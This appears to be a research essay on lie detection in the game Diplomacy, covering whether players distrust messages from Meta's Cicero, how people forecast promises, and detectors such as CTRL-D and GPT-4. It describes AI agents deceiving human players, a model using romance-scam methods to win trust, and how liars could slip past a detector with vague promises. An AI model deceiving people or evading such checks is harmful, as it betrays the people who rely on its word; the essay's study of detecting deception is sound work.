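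All the students faced humans before they faced the models, so some may have chosen lower numbers simply because they had practised more by then. When the researchers left out the session in which students had practised least, the difference in average choices fell to about four and was no longer statistically significant. Players also can't lie in this game. Still, the result is evidence that people can expect an AI to be clever, or even helpful, without expecting it to deceive them.

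In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. When they could exchange messages with their partner, people cooperated with an AI chatbot no less than with a human. Their most common strategy was to copy the partner's previous move when playing a human and to cooperate whatever happened when playing the AI. A suspicious player would be unlikely to cooperate unconditionally. But cooperation was so common that the researchers had few chances to see how people reacted to betrayal. The chatbot also wrote its own messages, so both the wording and the partner's identity differed between human and AI partners, as they did with Cicero.

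### Trust in the sender and belief in the message

A player can distrust a sender and still think that a particular message is true. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) examined a related distinction by asking people to judge identical apologies or accusations, some labelled as written with AI help. Readers treated the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. In Diplomacy, a player who receives a warm message from an AI might similarly ignore the warmth without thinking that anything in the message is false. But receivers in the games with Cicero had no neutral option, so some may have marked "lie" to show that they weren't impressed.

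When people don't know that they are talking to an AI, they may trust it more than they would a person. Participants in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) messaged a human and a language model for a week. Both partners followed the same instructions for winning trust, based on the methods of romance scammers. Participants reported trusting the model more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Once the researchers told them that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it.

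This counts against the idea that machine-written messages are inevitably less believable. However, the study was small, and a model that is good at friendly conversation may not be convincing when it offers to support a move into Munich. The model's success doesn't show that people would have believed Cicero if they had thought it was human.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could settle the question by separating who wrote a message from who the reader thinks wrote it. They would collect Diplomacy messages from people and from an AI, then show each message, with the map, to several players. Some would see the message labeled as written by a person, and others would see the same message labeled as written by an AI. Each player would mark it as true or as a suspected lie.

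Let $S_{HA}$ be the share of messages suspected when a human wrote them and the label says AI, and define $S_{HH}$, $S_{AH}$ and $S_{AA}$ in the same way, with the true writer first. The average effects of the label, $L$, and of the writing, $W$, are then

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{HA} - S_{HH}) + (S_{AA} - S_{AH})\right]$$

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{AH} - S_{HH}) + (S_{AA} - S_{HA})\right]$$

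Adding them gives $L + W = S_{AA} - S_{HH}$. If players had always guessed correctly who was Cicero, the existing games would tell us this sum, 14.4% minus 7.1%, or 7.3 percentage points. They would not tell us how to divide it between the two effects. With those rates, the new experiment would have the following results if only one of the effects were real:

| Writer and label | Only the writing matters | Only the label matters |
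|---|---|---|
| Human, labelled human | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Human, labelled AI | 7.1% | 14.4% |
| AI, labelled human | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| AI, labelled AI | 14.4% | 14.4% |

The two effects might also depend on each other. For example, an AI label could make readers look harder for mistakes, which would raise suspicion only of messages that contain them. Human messages with an AI label and AI messages with a human label might then both stay near 7%, and the averages $L$ and $W$ would not show that suspicion rose only for AI messages with an AI label.

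The researchers would need about 280 independent judgements of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 7.1% and 14.4%. In practice they would need more, because judgements by the same player are not independent.

To find out whether the suspicion was justified, researchers would also need the human senders' own truth-or-lie labels and the AI's logged plans. The human and AI messages should contain the same share of lies, about similar subjects. Otherwise, an apparent effect of the writing might only mean that one group lied more. Researchers could then calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates for each combination. An AI label might make people more suspicious without changing how well they tell lies from truth. For example, if the label led a player with the $d'$ of 0.77 from the all-human test games to doubt 12% of truthful messages instead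 of 5.5%, the player would also catch about 34% of lies instead of 20%.

Someone reading recorded messages can't reply or ask a neighbouring player whether the sender's story is true. Researchers could avoid this by assigning labels at random in live games, as Godazgar and colleagues did. But a player whose opponents think they are an AI may get colder replies and start writing differently, so after the opening messages the wording would no longer be the same under each label. Live games would still show how players act on their doubts. Researchers could compare each "truth" or "lie" mark with the receiver's orders, and ask separately how far the receiver trusted the sender. This would distinguish a player who thinks an AI is lying from one who believes its promise but offers it less in return.

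## Whether players can predict what an opponent will say and do

To choose their orders, players need to predict what an opponent will do, which is a different judgement from whether a message is sincere. England may believe Germany's promise to sail to Sweden but expect Germany to change its mind after talking to France. England may also disbelieve Germany's friendly assurances about their alliance and still be sure that the German fleet is going to Sweden, because Germany has no better move.

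Let $s$ be the probability that a promise is sincere, $k_1$ the probability that the sender keeps a sincere promise, and $k_0$ the probability that the sender does what it promised even though it was insincere. The probability $p$ that the sender keeps the promise is then

$$p = s k_1 + (1-s) k_0.$$

Suppose England is 80% sure that Germany is sincere, and thinks Germany would keep a sincere promise 70% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time. England would reasonably mark the message as true, but would give Germany only a 60% chance of going to Sweden ($p = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60$).

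### Acting on a promise that is 60% likely to be kept

Suppose England also has a fleet in the North Sea, which could either capture Belgium or support the fleet in Norway. Russia has an army in St Petersburg and could help Germany attack Norway. England's fleet in Norway would withstand that attack only with support from the North Sea.

If England guards Norway, its position stays the same whatever Germany does. If England relies on the promise and sends the second fleet to Belgium, it gains $G$ when Germany keeps its word and loses $L$, on balance, when Germany does not. Relying on the promise is the better choice when

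$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{L}{G} < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At 60%, the right-hand side is 1.5, so England should rely on the promise if its loss from a betrayal would be less than 1.5 times what it stands to gain. Suppose Belgium is worth one supply centre. If a betrayal would leave England one centre worse off, sending the fleet gains it $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ centres on average. If Germany and Russia would go on to attack Britain itself and leave England two centres worse off, the average is $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so England should guard Norway. It would need to be at least 67% confident that the promise would be kept to send the fleet away.

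The same forecast can therefore lead to either order, so England's choice doesn't show whether it thought Germany was lying.

Even an excellent forecaster might never get far above 60%. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), a paper about programs that play without talking, points out that players have to vary their moves at random, or their opponents could exploit them. In its example, a French army moving from Paris to Burgundy gets in if the German unit in Munich stays put, but neither gets in if Germany moves there too, so Germany has good reason to be unpredictable.

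### Forecasts in Diplomacy

There seem to be no published studies in which Diplomacy players forecast a human or AI opponent's orders or next message. Wongkamjan and colleagues came close in their games with Cicero, where players had to record their own plans. If they had also asked players how likely each promise was to be kept, they could have checked those forecasts against the orders.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that an AI's moves can be hard to interpret. In Gunboat Diplomacy, a version of the game without talking, players must infer one another's intentions from moves alone, and some moves serve mainly as signals. Dharna and colleagues describe how Diplodocus, a program that Meta built for this version, entered an Austrian home centre early in one game, which players would often take as an act of war. It also tended to abandon areas that people would consider vital and push into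 ones that were easier to defend. An opponent who expected it to follow human conventions could easily have predicted its moves wrongly, but nobody recorded any such predictions.

The closest measurements come from simpler games, in which one person makes a promise and another has to guess whether they will keep it.

### A promise to roll a die

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg paired participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, as players A and B. If A stayed out, each received $5 in some sessions and $7 in others. If A went in, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolled, B got $10, and A got $12 unless the die came up one, in which case A got nothing. A roll was worth $10 to A on average. B could send A a written message before either chose.

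A's problem resembles England's. If B is 60% likely to roll, A earns an average of $6 by going in, which is more than a guaranteed $5 but less than a guaranteed $7.

Of the 91 B players who could send messages, 48 promised to roll or said they intended to. Of these, 38 (79%) rolled, compared with 14 (33%) of the other 43. The A players sensibly went in more often after a promise (79%) than without one (37%).

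But the A players showed no ability to tell which promises B would keep. After a promise, B rolled in 30 of the 38 cases where A went in (79%) and 8 of the 10 where A stayed out (80%). The second group is very small, and some A players in it may have trusted B but stayed out because they disliked the risk.

Charness and Dufwenberg also paid A players for accurate guesses, but asked them to guess the share of all B players who had rolled, not whether their own partner had. Those who had received a promise guessed 64% on average, and the others guessed 51%. This gap is much smaller than the gap in behaviour. It doesn't show that players undervalued promises, because one partner's promise is weak evidence about everybody else.

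Whether promises would be equally informative in Diplomacy depends partly on why people keep them. Charness and Dufwenberg argue that people feel guilty about letting down someone who was counting on them. *Why do people keep their promises* (Vanberg, 2008) argues that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. If guilt is the reason, promises should be less informative in games where people expect to be deceived. Charness and Dufwenberg give the example of poker, where nobody feels guilty about misleading talk because nobody expects the truth. Diplomacy players expect some lies, but they rely on each other far more than poker players do.

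### Predicting contestants on television

*Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012) used a Dutch television game show to test how well people could predict what particular individuals would do. At the end of each episode, two finalists talked to each other, then each chose whether to share or grab a prize, typically about €1,700. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took it all. If both grabbed, neither got anything.

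The researchers showed edited episodes to 169 people, mostly students, who estimated each finalist's probability of sharing once before the speeches and once after. They paid observers using a quadratic scoring rule, which rewards people for stating what they believe. An observer who reports a probability $x$ receives a penalty proportional to $(1-x)^2$ if the player shares and to $x^2$ if the player grabs. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% has an expected penalty of $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$ for reporting 60%, but 0.40 for reporting 100%.

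Finalists shared 43% of the time. The observers' forecasts of sharing were about seven percentage points higher for players who went on to share than for players who grabbed. When the researchers converted each forecast into a prediction of "share" or "grab", only 52% were right, whereas predicting "grab" every time would have been right about 57% of the time. The forecasts therefore contained a little useful information that yes-or-no answers would have hidden. The labels in Diplomacy studies also hide this kind of information, since a player may mark a promise as true whether it seems 60% or 95% likely to be kept.

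The best clue was whether a player volunteered a promise. Finalists who promised to share without being asked shared 73% of the time. Those who promised only when the presenter asked about their intentions shared 26% of the time, about the same as those who made no promise. Observers raised their forecasts only about five points more after a voluntary promise than after no promise. They correctly expected women to share more often than men but underestimated the difference. They missed that players who had contributed more of the prize money were more likely to grab it.

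Observers couldn't tell true promises from false ones when players volunteered them. Belot and colleagues report that observers could tell them apart when players were answering a question from the presenter, perhaps because surprise makes it harder to lie well. Observers raised their average forecast from 43% to 53% for players who answered truthfully, and lowered it from 56% to 52% for players who lied.

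This is weak evidence that a direct question exposes liars. Judging from the percentages in the paper, only about five players answered the presenter truthfully, and the observers' final forecasts were almost identical for truthful players and liars. Observers whose first forecasts were very high or low also tended to give less extreme ones the second time, though Belot and colleagues say their result holds after they adjust for the first forecast. A Diplomacy player who asks an ally a direct question in writing also gives the ally time to compose an answer.

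### Predicting from a written note

Diplomacy players usually have only text to judge by, as did the readers in *Promises and lies* (Chen and Houser, 2016). The researchers collected 80 handwritten notes from a three-player game. Each writer wanted another player to enter a deal, after which the writer could cooperate or take everything. Later, 93 students read notes from the game, classified each as a promise or empty talk, and guessed what its writer had done, earning money for correct guesses.

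Most readers classified 62 of the notes as promises. On average, they expected 71% of the promises to be kept, but the writers kept only 58%. The readers' guesses about promises were right 53% of the time. Someone who trusted 71% of the promises at random would do just as well:

$$0.71 \times 0.58 + 0.29 \times 0.42 \approx 0.53$$

Belot and colleagues object to this kind of random guessing as the standard, because a person can often do better by giving the same answer every time. Here, someone who trusted every promise would have been right 58% of the time.

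Readers did somewhat better over all 80 notes, with 56% correct, because they rightly expected less from empty talk. But they would have scored 60% by trusting every promise and nothing else.

Writers kept only 7 of the 22 promises that mentioned money, compared with 29 of the other 40, but readers trusted both kinds about equally. A reader who trusted only the promises that didn't mention money would have been right about 44 of the 62, or 71%. Readers put more trust in longer promises, although writers kept only 47% of the promises that were longer than the median. However, a rule chosen after seeing the answers will usually do worse on new notes, and the rule about money may be of no use in a game where money never comes up.

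The forecasts from the three experiments can be compared with what players did. For the die game, the forecasts are the guesses about all B players.

| Game and message | Players who cooperated | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Die game, promise | 79% | 64% |
| Die game, no promise | 33% | 51% |
| Television show, voluntary promise | 73% | 55% |
| Television show, promise when asked | 26% | 52% |
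| Television show, no promise | 28% | 50% |
| Written notes, promise | 58% | 71% |
| Written notes, empty talk | 33% | 28% |

People were too pessimistic about voluntary promises on television and too optimistic about promises in the notes, so they don't seem to trust promises too much or too little in general. In all three games, they correctly expected more from players who had volunteered a promise than from players who had promised nothing, but they could barely tell, if at all, which of those promises would be kept.

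These forecasters were dealing with strangers who each made only one choice. Diplomacy players know their allies' records and interests, so they might well make better forecasts.

### Buying on a language model's word

Humans made all of these promises. The closest evidence on AI senders comes from a sales game in *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a framework for studying how people and language models bargain, trade and persuade. In the basic version, the seller knows whether a product is good and sends the buyer a message about it. The buyer then decides whether to buy at a fixed price. The seller profits from every sale, but the buyer benefits only if the product is good.

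In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) analysed 3,180 decisions by people who played as buyers against language models. Each game had 20 rounds, and the product's quality was drawn again each round. The buyers saw a name such as "Alice" and did not learn that the seller was an AI, so an "AI" label can't explain their choices.

If the game had only one round, a rational buyer would ignore the message, because the seller would gain from praising every product. Over 20 rounds, buyers can compare the seller's claims with the quality of the products, and a seller who lies may lose later sales.

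The researchers tested how well other language models could predict these decisions. They compared models trained to give answers people approve of with earlier versions without this training. In the first round, the trained models predicted better in 30 of 53 comparisons. From the second round on, the earlier versions did better in 31 of 39. The researchers think people's choices come to depend on their history with the seller, and that the trained models are worse at predicting reactions such as retaliation.

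That is indirect evidence that buyers judged the seller by its record. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence from a related game, in which a program promoted hotels by using fixed rules to choose which review to show. People's decisions depended on the current review and on whether earlier reviews had proved reliable. A predictor trained on simulated customers' choices was noticeably less accurate at predicting real people's choices when the simulated customers could see only the last one or two rounds.

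A purchase is weak evidence that the buyer believed the seller. Suppose a good product is worth $v$ to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is $c$. A buyer who thinks the product has a probability $q$ of being good, and who cares only about the average gain in that round, should buy when

$$qv > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{c}{v}.$$

If a good product is worth $4 and the price is $1, the buyer should buy whenever the chance that it is good exceeds 25%, so a buyer who thinks the seller is probably lying could still buy. If the price rises to $3, a buyer who thinks the seller is probably honest, but is only 70% sure the product is good, should refuse. A buyer might also ignore the message and buy because most products so far have been good. In a repeated game, some people may buy to test a new seller, or refuse a product they think is good to punish an earlier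 lie.

Researchers could learn more about what buyers believe by varying the price. A buyer who would pay $2 for the $4 product but not $2.40 presumably puts the chance that it is good between 50% and 60%. Researchers could also ask buyers for that probability directly, as Belot and colleagues did, and ask separately whether they think the seller is telling the truth.

Even without these questions, the sales game has an advantage over the games with Cicero. When the seller knows the product's quality, researchers can tell which of the seller's factual claims were false when it made them. They can then compare how often people bought after false praise and after true praise from the same model. If people bought less often after false praise, they had some ability to avoid the model's lies, though they might have relied on the seller's record rather than anything in the message.

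## Whether messages carry signs of lying that players overlook

Players may miss lies because they overlook signs in the messages, or because there are no signs to find. In RogueAI, a simple program identified the deceptive suspect using features of the answers that most visitors failed to use. If lies in Diplomacy have similar features, players could learn to look for them, or a program could warn players. Otherwise, players will have to rely on other evidence, such as a neighbour's account of the same conversation.

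When a program catches more lies than players do, that suggests the players missed signs they could have used. But the comparison is fair only if both had the same information, and in several studies they did not.

### Language before a betrayal

In one online game, Austria called Germany's plan perfect, wrote "Happy to follow through", and immediately invaded German territory. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) quote this exchange in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* and ask whether the wording of friendly messages can show that an attack is coming.

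The researchers used 249 games from two websites, with about 145,000 messages. Nobody had labelled the messages as true or false, so the researchers identified betrayals from the players' orders. They counted two players as friends if each had helped the other over at least three seasons (a season is half a game year). If the friendship ended with at least two hostile acts, such as invasions, they called it a betrayal, and the player who attacked first was the betrayer. They matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game, then compared what the players had written while they were still helping each other.

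Future betrayers wrote more positively than their victims, and more positively than players in lasting friendships. Victims used more words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter". Players whose friendship ended in betrayal also tended to send each other unequal numbers of messages. Expressions of opinion or suspicion made no clear difference. Betrayers were slightly more polite than victims over the whole friendship, but just before the attack they became less polite and their victims became more polite.

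These differences were real but small. The researchers used a logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of the cues, to predict whether each of 1,375 seasons came from a friendship that would end in betrayal. Its predictions were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always answering "no".

A second program analyzed only friendships that ended in betrayal, to identify the last season before the break. Those seasons made up 14% of the total, and the program's F1 was 31%. A program that flagged every season would have scored about 25%. Of the second program's false alarms, 39% were only slightly early, coming within two seasons of the last friendly act.

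Niculae and colleagues say their program used signals the players had missed. But they included only victims who were still helping the betrayer in the last season before the attack. A player who expected the betrayal and attacked first would count as the betrayer, and one who quietly stopped helping might not count at all. The victims did poorly because of how they were chosen, as the researchers acknowledge, so their results don't show how often players in general see a betrayal coming.

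It is also unclear whether the signs reveal lying. Some betrayers may not have decided to attack when they wrote the messages. The researchers suggest that a victim's demands may have made the friendship less attractive and hastened its end. In that case, a player who read the messages correctly would have learned that an ally was unhappy, not that the ally was lying.

Players can also use the map, which the program did not have, and the length of the friendship, which the matching removed as a clue. In the full data, a friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for players who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. The number of armies an ally has on the border may be better evidence than the cheerful tone of their messages.

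### Programs trained on labelled lies

Peskov and colleagues could test for signs of lying more directly, because the players in their study had labelled each lie they sent. The researchers trained several programs on nine games, used a tenth game to adjust them, and tested them on the two games in which players caught 42 of 207 lies.

The simplest programs looked only at which words a message contained. Words that profess sincerity, such as "honest", "sincerely" and "frankly", counted towards a lie, while "dude", "man", question words and everyday references to time, such as "weekend", counted towards the truth. Place names also helped, because messages about contested regions, such as Budapest and Sevastopol, were more likely to be lies than messages about Berlin, which is usually more secure. A player could notice any of these patterns, but each is weak, and a liar who knew about them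 could easily avoid the words.

The best program was an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads words in order while keeping a memory of earlier ones. It also used what the two players had said before and their relative strength, measured by the difference in their numbers of supply centres. The earlier conversation helped when France told Austria that it was worried about an alliance between Russia and Turkey. Austria believed this, and a version of the program given only that message classified it as truthful. A version also given the preceding question, about whether Austria and Turkey were working together, classified it as a lie.

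Overall, the best program did about as well as the players, but it caught different lies:

| | Program caught it | Program missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player caught it | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| Player missed it | 28 | 137 | 165 |
| Total | 38 | 169 | 207 |

The program and the players caught ten of the same lies, when about eight would be expected if they had caught lies independently. Lies that one caught were therefore hardly any easier for the other to catch. The program did better with vague excuses and grand promises about the future. Players did better with claims they could check with somebody else, which the program couldn't do because it saw only one conversation at a time.

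This suggests that a player and a program could do better together. If players had doubted every message that either they or the program suspected, they would have caught 70 of the 207 lies, or 34%. They would also have wrongly doubted 223 of the 2,268 truthful messages, or 9.8%. This count follows from the paper's finding that the player and the program were both right about 2,055 of the 2,475 messages. Ten of those were lies, so both correctly trusted 2,045 truthful messages, and one or both doubted the other 223.

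Players with the same ability would have had to doubt about 12% of truthful messages to catch as many lies just by being more suspicious. With the program, they would therefore have raised roughly 40 fewer false alarms over two games, but they would still have missed two-thirds of the lies.

The researchers also trained programs to predict which messages players would suspect. None had an F1 score above 16%, compared with about 12% for random labelling, while several of the programs trained to detect actual lies scored above 20%. The programs therefore found little in the conversation or the balance of power that predicted players' suspicions. Players may have been relying on the map and on other conversations, or they may have differed in what they found suspicious.

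### An offer that is too good to be true

A lie about a move has to fit the position on the board, and a program that plays well can estimate who would gain if the other player believed the lie. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues used this idea to build CTRL-D, short for "counterfactual RL against deception". RL is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method by which Cicero learned to value positions.

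CTRL-D first translates a message into a proposal, using the same kind of parser that the researchers used to find broken commitments. The proposal consists of the orders the sender wants the receiver to give, $\hat a_i$, and the orders the sender promises to give, $\hat a_j$. CTRL-D also needs the orders the receiver would otherwise have given, $a_i$, which it samples from the moves Cicero rates as good for that player. Finally, it needs orders the sender might give instead of the promised ones, $a_j$.

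It then uses Cicero's estimates of how well each player would do, $u_i$ for the receiver and $u_j$ for the sender, to calculate three numbers:

$$\text{Bait} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat a_j)$$

$$\text{Switch} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i, a_j)$$

$$\text{Edge} = u_j(\hat a_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)$$

Bait is what the receiver gains by accepting the proposal if the sender keeps the promise. Switch is what the receiver loses if it accepts and the sender breaks the promise. Edge is what a sender who breaks the promise gains from the receiver's acceptance.

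For example, suppose Germany asks England to send its North Sea fleet to Belgium and promises to sail to Sweden. England had planned to use that fleet to guard Norway, which Germany could attack. Here are some invented values, on a scale where 100 is a certain win:

| | Germany sails to Sweden | Germany attacks Norway |
|---|---|---|
| England's fleet goes to Belgium | England 30 | England 15, Germany 28 |
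| England's fleet guards Norway | England 24 | Germany 20 |

The bait is $30 - 24 = 6$, because England would do better in Belgium if Germany kept its word. The switch is $30 - 15 = 15$, because England would be worse off if it believed the offer and Germany attacked. The edge is $28 - 20 = 8$, because Germany would profit from England's mistake.

In the last step, a language model called BERT converts the message's wording into a list of numbers. A small neural network combines this list with the bait, switch and edge values to classify the message as a lie or not. The network was trained on 1,844 messages from the data Peskov and colleagues collected.

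These numbers measure the opportunity for deception better than the motive. None of them directly compares what Germany would get by attacking with what it would get by keeping its promise. If sailing to Sweden were worth 32 to Germany, it would have no reason to attack for 28, but the bait, switch and edge would be the same. A fourth number could capture this:

$$\text{Temptation} = u_j(\hat a_i, a_j) - u_j(\hat a_i, \hat a_j)$$

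In the example, it would be $28 - 32 = -4$. Temptation may still affect CTRL-D's result indirectly if the alternative it evaluates is usually the sender's best move.

### How well CTRL-D worked

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 other messages, including 80 lies. They compared it with the LSTM and with Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. Llama received a description of the board, the conversation and the orders that Cicero expected from the sender. One version judged directly whether the sender was being deceptive, and the other checked whether the expected orders matched the message.

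| Detector | Precision | Hit rate | Lie F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95% | 24% | 38% |
| CTRL-D with proposals corrected by hand | 96% | 30% | 46% |
| LSTM with conversation and relative strength | 26% | 17% | 21% |
| Llama, direct judgement | 9.5% | 55% | 16% |
| Llama, comparing orders | 15% | 6.5% | 9% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Players in the two test games caught 20% of the lies, and CTRL-D caught a similar share. But when those players suspected a message, it was a lie only about a quarter of the time. If the result holds up, some lies carry signs that players could use to avoid most of their false alarms.

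CTRL-D's one false alarm was over Germany's promise not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre if Russia kept its Baltic fleet focused on Sweden. CTRL-D had correctly detected that Germany could gain in the short term by betraying Russia, but Germany kept its word.

CTRL-D could not evaluate 41 of the lies it missed because they contained no proposal it could translate. If all 19 lies it caught contained such a proposal, it caught about half of the lies that did. It has little to evaluate when a player feigns friendship or makes a false excuse, and players also tended to believe those lies.

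There are two reasons to be cautious about the 95%. The test messages came from the same twelve games as the training messages, so CTRL-D may have learned something about particular players or conversations. Peskov and colleagues tested their programs on separate games, which is a harder test. The published results also don't include a version of CTRL-D that used the wording without the bait, switch and edge, so it is unclear how much those three numbers contributed.

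The researchers then tried CTRL-D on Meta's collection of 40,000 games, which has no lie labels. It flagged 1.4% of messages. Human reviewers compared the flagged messages with the final orders and judged 73% of the messages deceptive. When Llama compared orders, it flagged 6.6% of messages, with a precision of 28%. When it judged messages directly, it flagged 41%, too many for people to check.

CTRL-D's lower precision here may be the fairer estimate, but the reviewers looked for broken commitments, so they would have counted honest promises that the sender later dropped. Because they checked only flagged messages, the share of broken commitments that CTRL-D caught is unknown. The paper doesn't give separate results for messages from humans and from Cicero, so it doesn't show whether CTRL-D detects an AI's lies as well as a person's.

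### Language models as lie detectors

Llama's direct judgements were only slightly better than random, as 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies, compared with 8% of all test messages. It tended to treat any difference between a message and Cicero's expected orders as a contradiction, although players usually have several reasonable moves, of which Cicero's choice is only one.

Larger models did better with a second attempt. Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, used 915 messages from a single game in the data of Peskov and colleagues. The method had three steps:

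1. GPT-3, an OpenAI model, read a conversation and listed the messages it thought were lies, with reasons.
2. GPT-4, a stronger model, commented on the list without knowing the right answers.
3. GPT-4 then revised the list in light of the comments.

Judging from the improvements the paper reports, GPT-4 had a lie F1 of about 22% on its own and about 30% with this method. The players had scored 24.7% on the same messages, and the best program from Peskov and colleagues scored 31.8%. When expert Diplomacy players wrote the comments in the second step, the most helpful expert's comments raised GPT-4's score only to about 23%. A second round of GPT-4's comments did not improve the score further.

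However, the models saw the orders from the end of the turn, which players can't see when they judge a message. In one conversation, France told England that Germany had offered to send its fleet from Holland to the North Sea. GPT-4 suspected a lie because the orders, which England had not yet seen, showed that Germany had tried to move the fleet to Belgium. Comparing the models' scores with the players' therefore doesn't show that the players overlooked anything.

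The result is more useful as evidence that the task is hard. Even after seeing the orders, the models did only slightly better than players who hadn't. According to one of the experts, GPT-3 often made mistakes about where units were and which regions were adjacent. It also treated failed moves as broken promises, and sometimes mistook two allies' discussion of deceiving a third player for lies to each other.

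Banerjee and colleagues ran these tests in 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes about the map, but it may still be poor at detecting lies. In 2026, Markowitz and Levine's four models did little better than guessing on a task that involved no map. The models that Cui and colleagues tested did better at identifying wolves, after seeing labelled examples.

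A model may detect lies better from more of the conversation than from a single sentence. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) used earlier dialogue to detect deceptive messages in a hidden-role game, and recommends further work on this approach. Players in such games keep the same role throughout, so their earlier statements can help reveal it. In Diplomacy, however, an ally may be honest for several game years before telling its first important lie, and the earlier messages could make that lie more convincing.

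### Whether people would follow a warning

Even an accurate detector helps only if players use it well. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed CTRL-D as a source of "friction", a warning that makes someone stop and think before accepting an offer, but they had not tested it with live players.

On paper, its warnings are worth heeding. At CTRL-D's lower precision of 73%, the cost ratio above which doubt is the better choice falls to

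$$\frac{1 - 0.73}{0.73} \approx 0.37,$$

compared with about three for the players' own suspicions. A player should therefore doubt a flagged message even if believing a lie does only half as much harm as doubting the truth.

People don't always follow good advice about lies, however. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people each read ten short accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident. Half the accounts were false. Beside each account was a verdict from what participants believed was an AI lie detector, shown on a slider from confidently deceptive to confidently truthful. Participants gave their own judgement on an identical slider. The researchers had invented the detector to control its accuracy. They told some participants that it was right 89% of the time and others 54%, and it performed accordingly.

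They scored both the participants and the detector with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher rating for truthfulness than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_T > s_L) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_T = s_L),$$

where $s_T$ and $s_L$ are the ratings of the true and false accounts. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. If a judge rates two true accounts 80 and 40 and two false ones 60 and 10, the true account has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

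| Detector | Detector alone | People who saw its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 89% accurate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% accurate | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The accurate detector seems to have helped people a good deal, since those with the poor one did little better than guessing. But they would have done even better by copying its answers. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so being more cautious than the detector wouldn't have lowered their score. In the example, halving every rating would still give 0.75. People must have changed the order, by trusting some accounts that the detector correctly rated as likely false or doubting some that it correctly rated as likely true.

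Participants disagreed with the detector most when it classified an account as false. On a 100-point scale, they rated those accounts about 19 points more truthful than the detector did, on average. They rated accounts it classified as true only five points less truthful than it did. The more confident the detector was that an account was false, the more their ratings differed from its own.

This last result may be partly arithmetic. If the detector rates an account 5 out of 100 for truthfulness, a participant who rates it 25 differs by 20 points but still thinks it is a lie. If the detector rates it 45, a cautious participant can stay close to that rating. So a larger gap after a confident accusation doesn't always mean that the participant rejected it, although the lower AUC shows that people often departed from the detector in ways that made their judgments worse.

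Loconte and colleagues suggest two explanations for why participants departed from the detector's verdicts. People overestimate their ability to spot lies, and participants who thought they were better than the detector tended to depart further from its verdicts. People also presume honesty, as Levine's theory holds, and may be reluctant to risk a false accusation when the detector gives no reasons. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, so they may also have had little reason to give up their own impressions.

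The paper reviews earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one by Kleinberg and Verschuere, a program alone was right 69% of the time, but when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts, accuracy fell to about chance. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people who chose to see a program's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw it automatically. Diplomacy players might therefore take a warning more seriously if they had asked for it.

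### Warnings during a game

Diplomacy players have better reasons than these participants to overrule a detector, because they know things it doesn't. England may have heard from France that Germany is about to attack, or may know that Germany has kept every promise for five years. Loconte and colleagues cite a review that found people and AI tend to work well together on tasks where people alone do better than the AI. Players are better than programs at detecting lies they can check with a neighbour, but CTRL-D seems to be better at detecting lies about moves. So a player would need to know which kind of lie a warning was about.

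The closest test in live games of whether players would heed warnings about lies looked at advice on how to play. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) turned Cicero into an adviser that suggested moves and messages to 41 players in twelve games. Novices accepted 32.6% of its suggested moves and 6.3% of its suggested messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. The adviser updated its suggestions every time a player sent a message, so players could not have accepted them all. Still, the difference between the groups suggests that experienced players would often ignore warnings about lies too.

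Players may benefit from advice without following it. Gu and colleagues found that players tended to gain slightly more territory in turns when they saw both kinds of advice than in turns when they saw none. A warning might likewise help a player who still marked the message as true, if it led them to ask another neighbour a question or leave a fleet at home.

Warnings could also do harm, because players may take the absence of one as reassurance. In the test of CTRL-D, 61 of the 980 unflagged messages (6.2%) were lies, compared with 8% of all messages, so a message without a warning is only slightly less likely than average to be a lie. Liars who knew that a program was checking proposals against the map could also adapt by offering vague friendship instead of specific promises.

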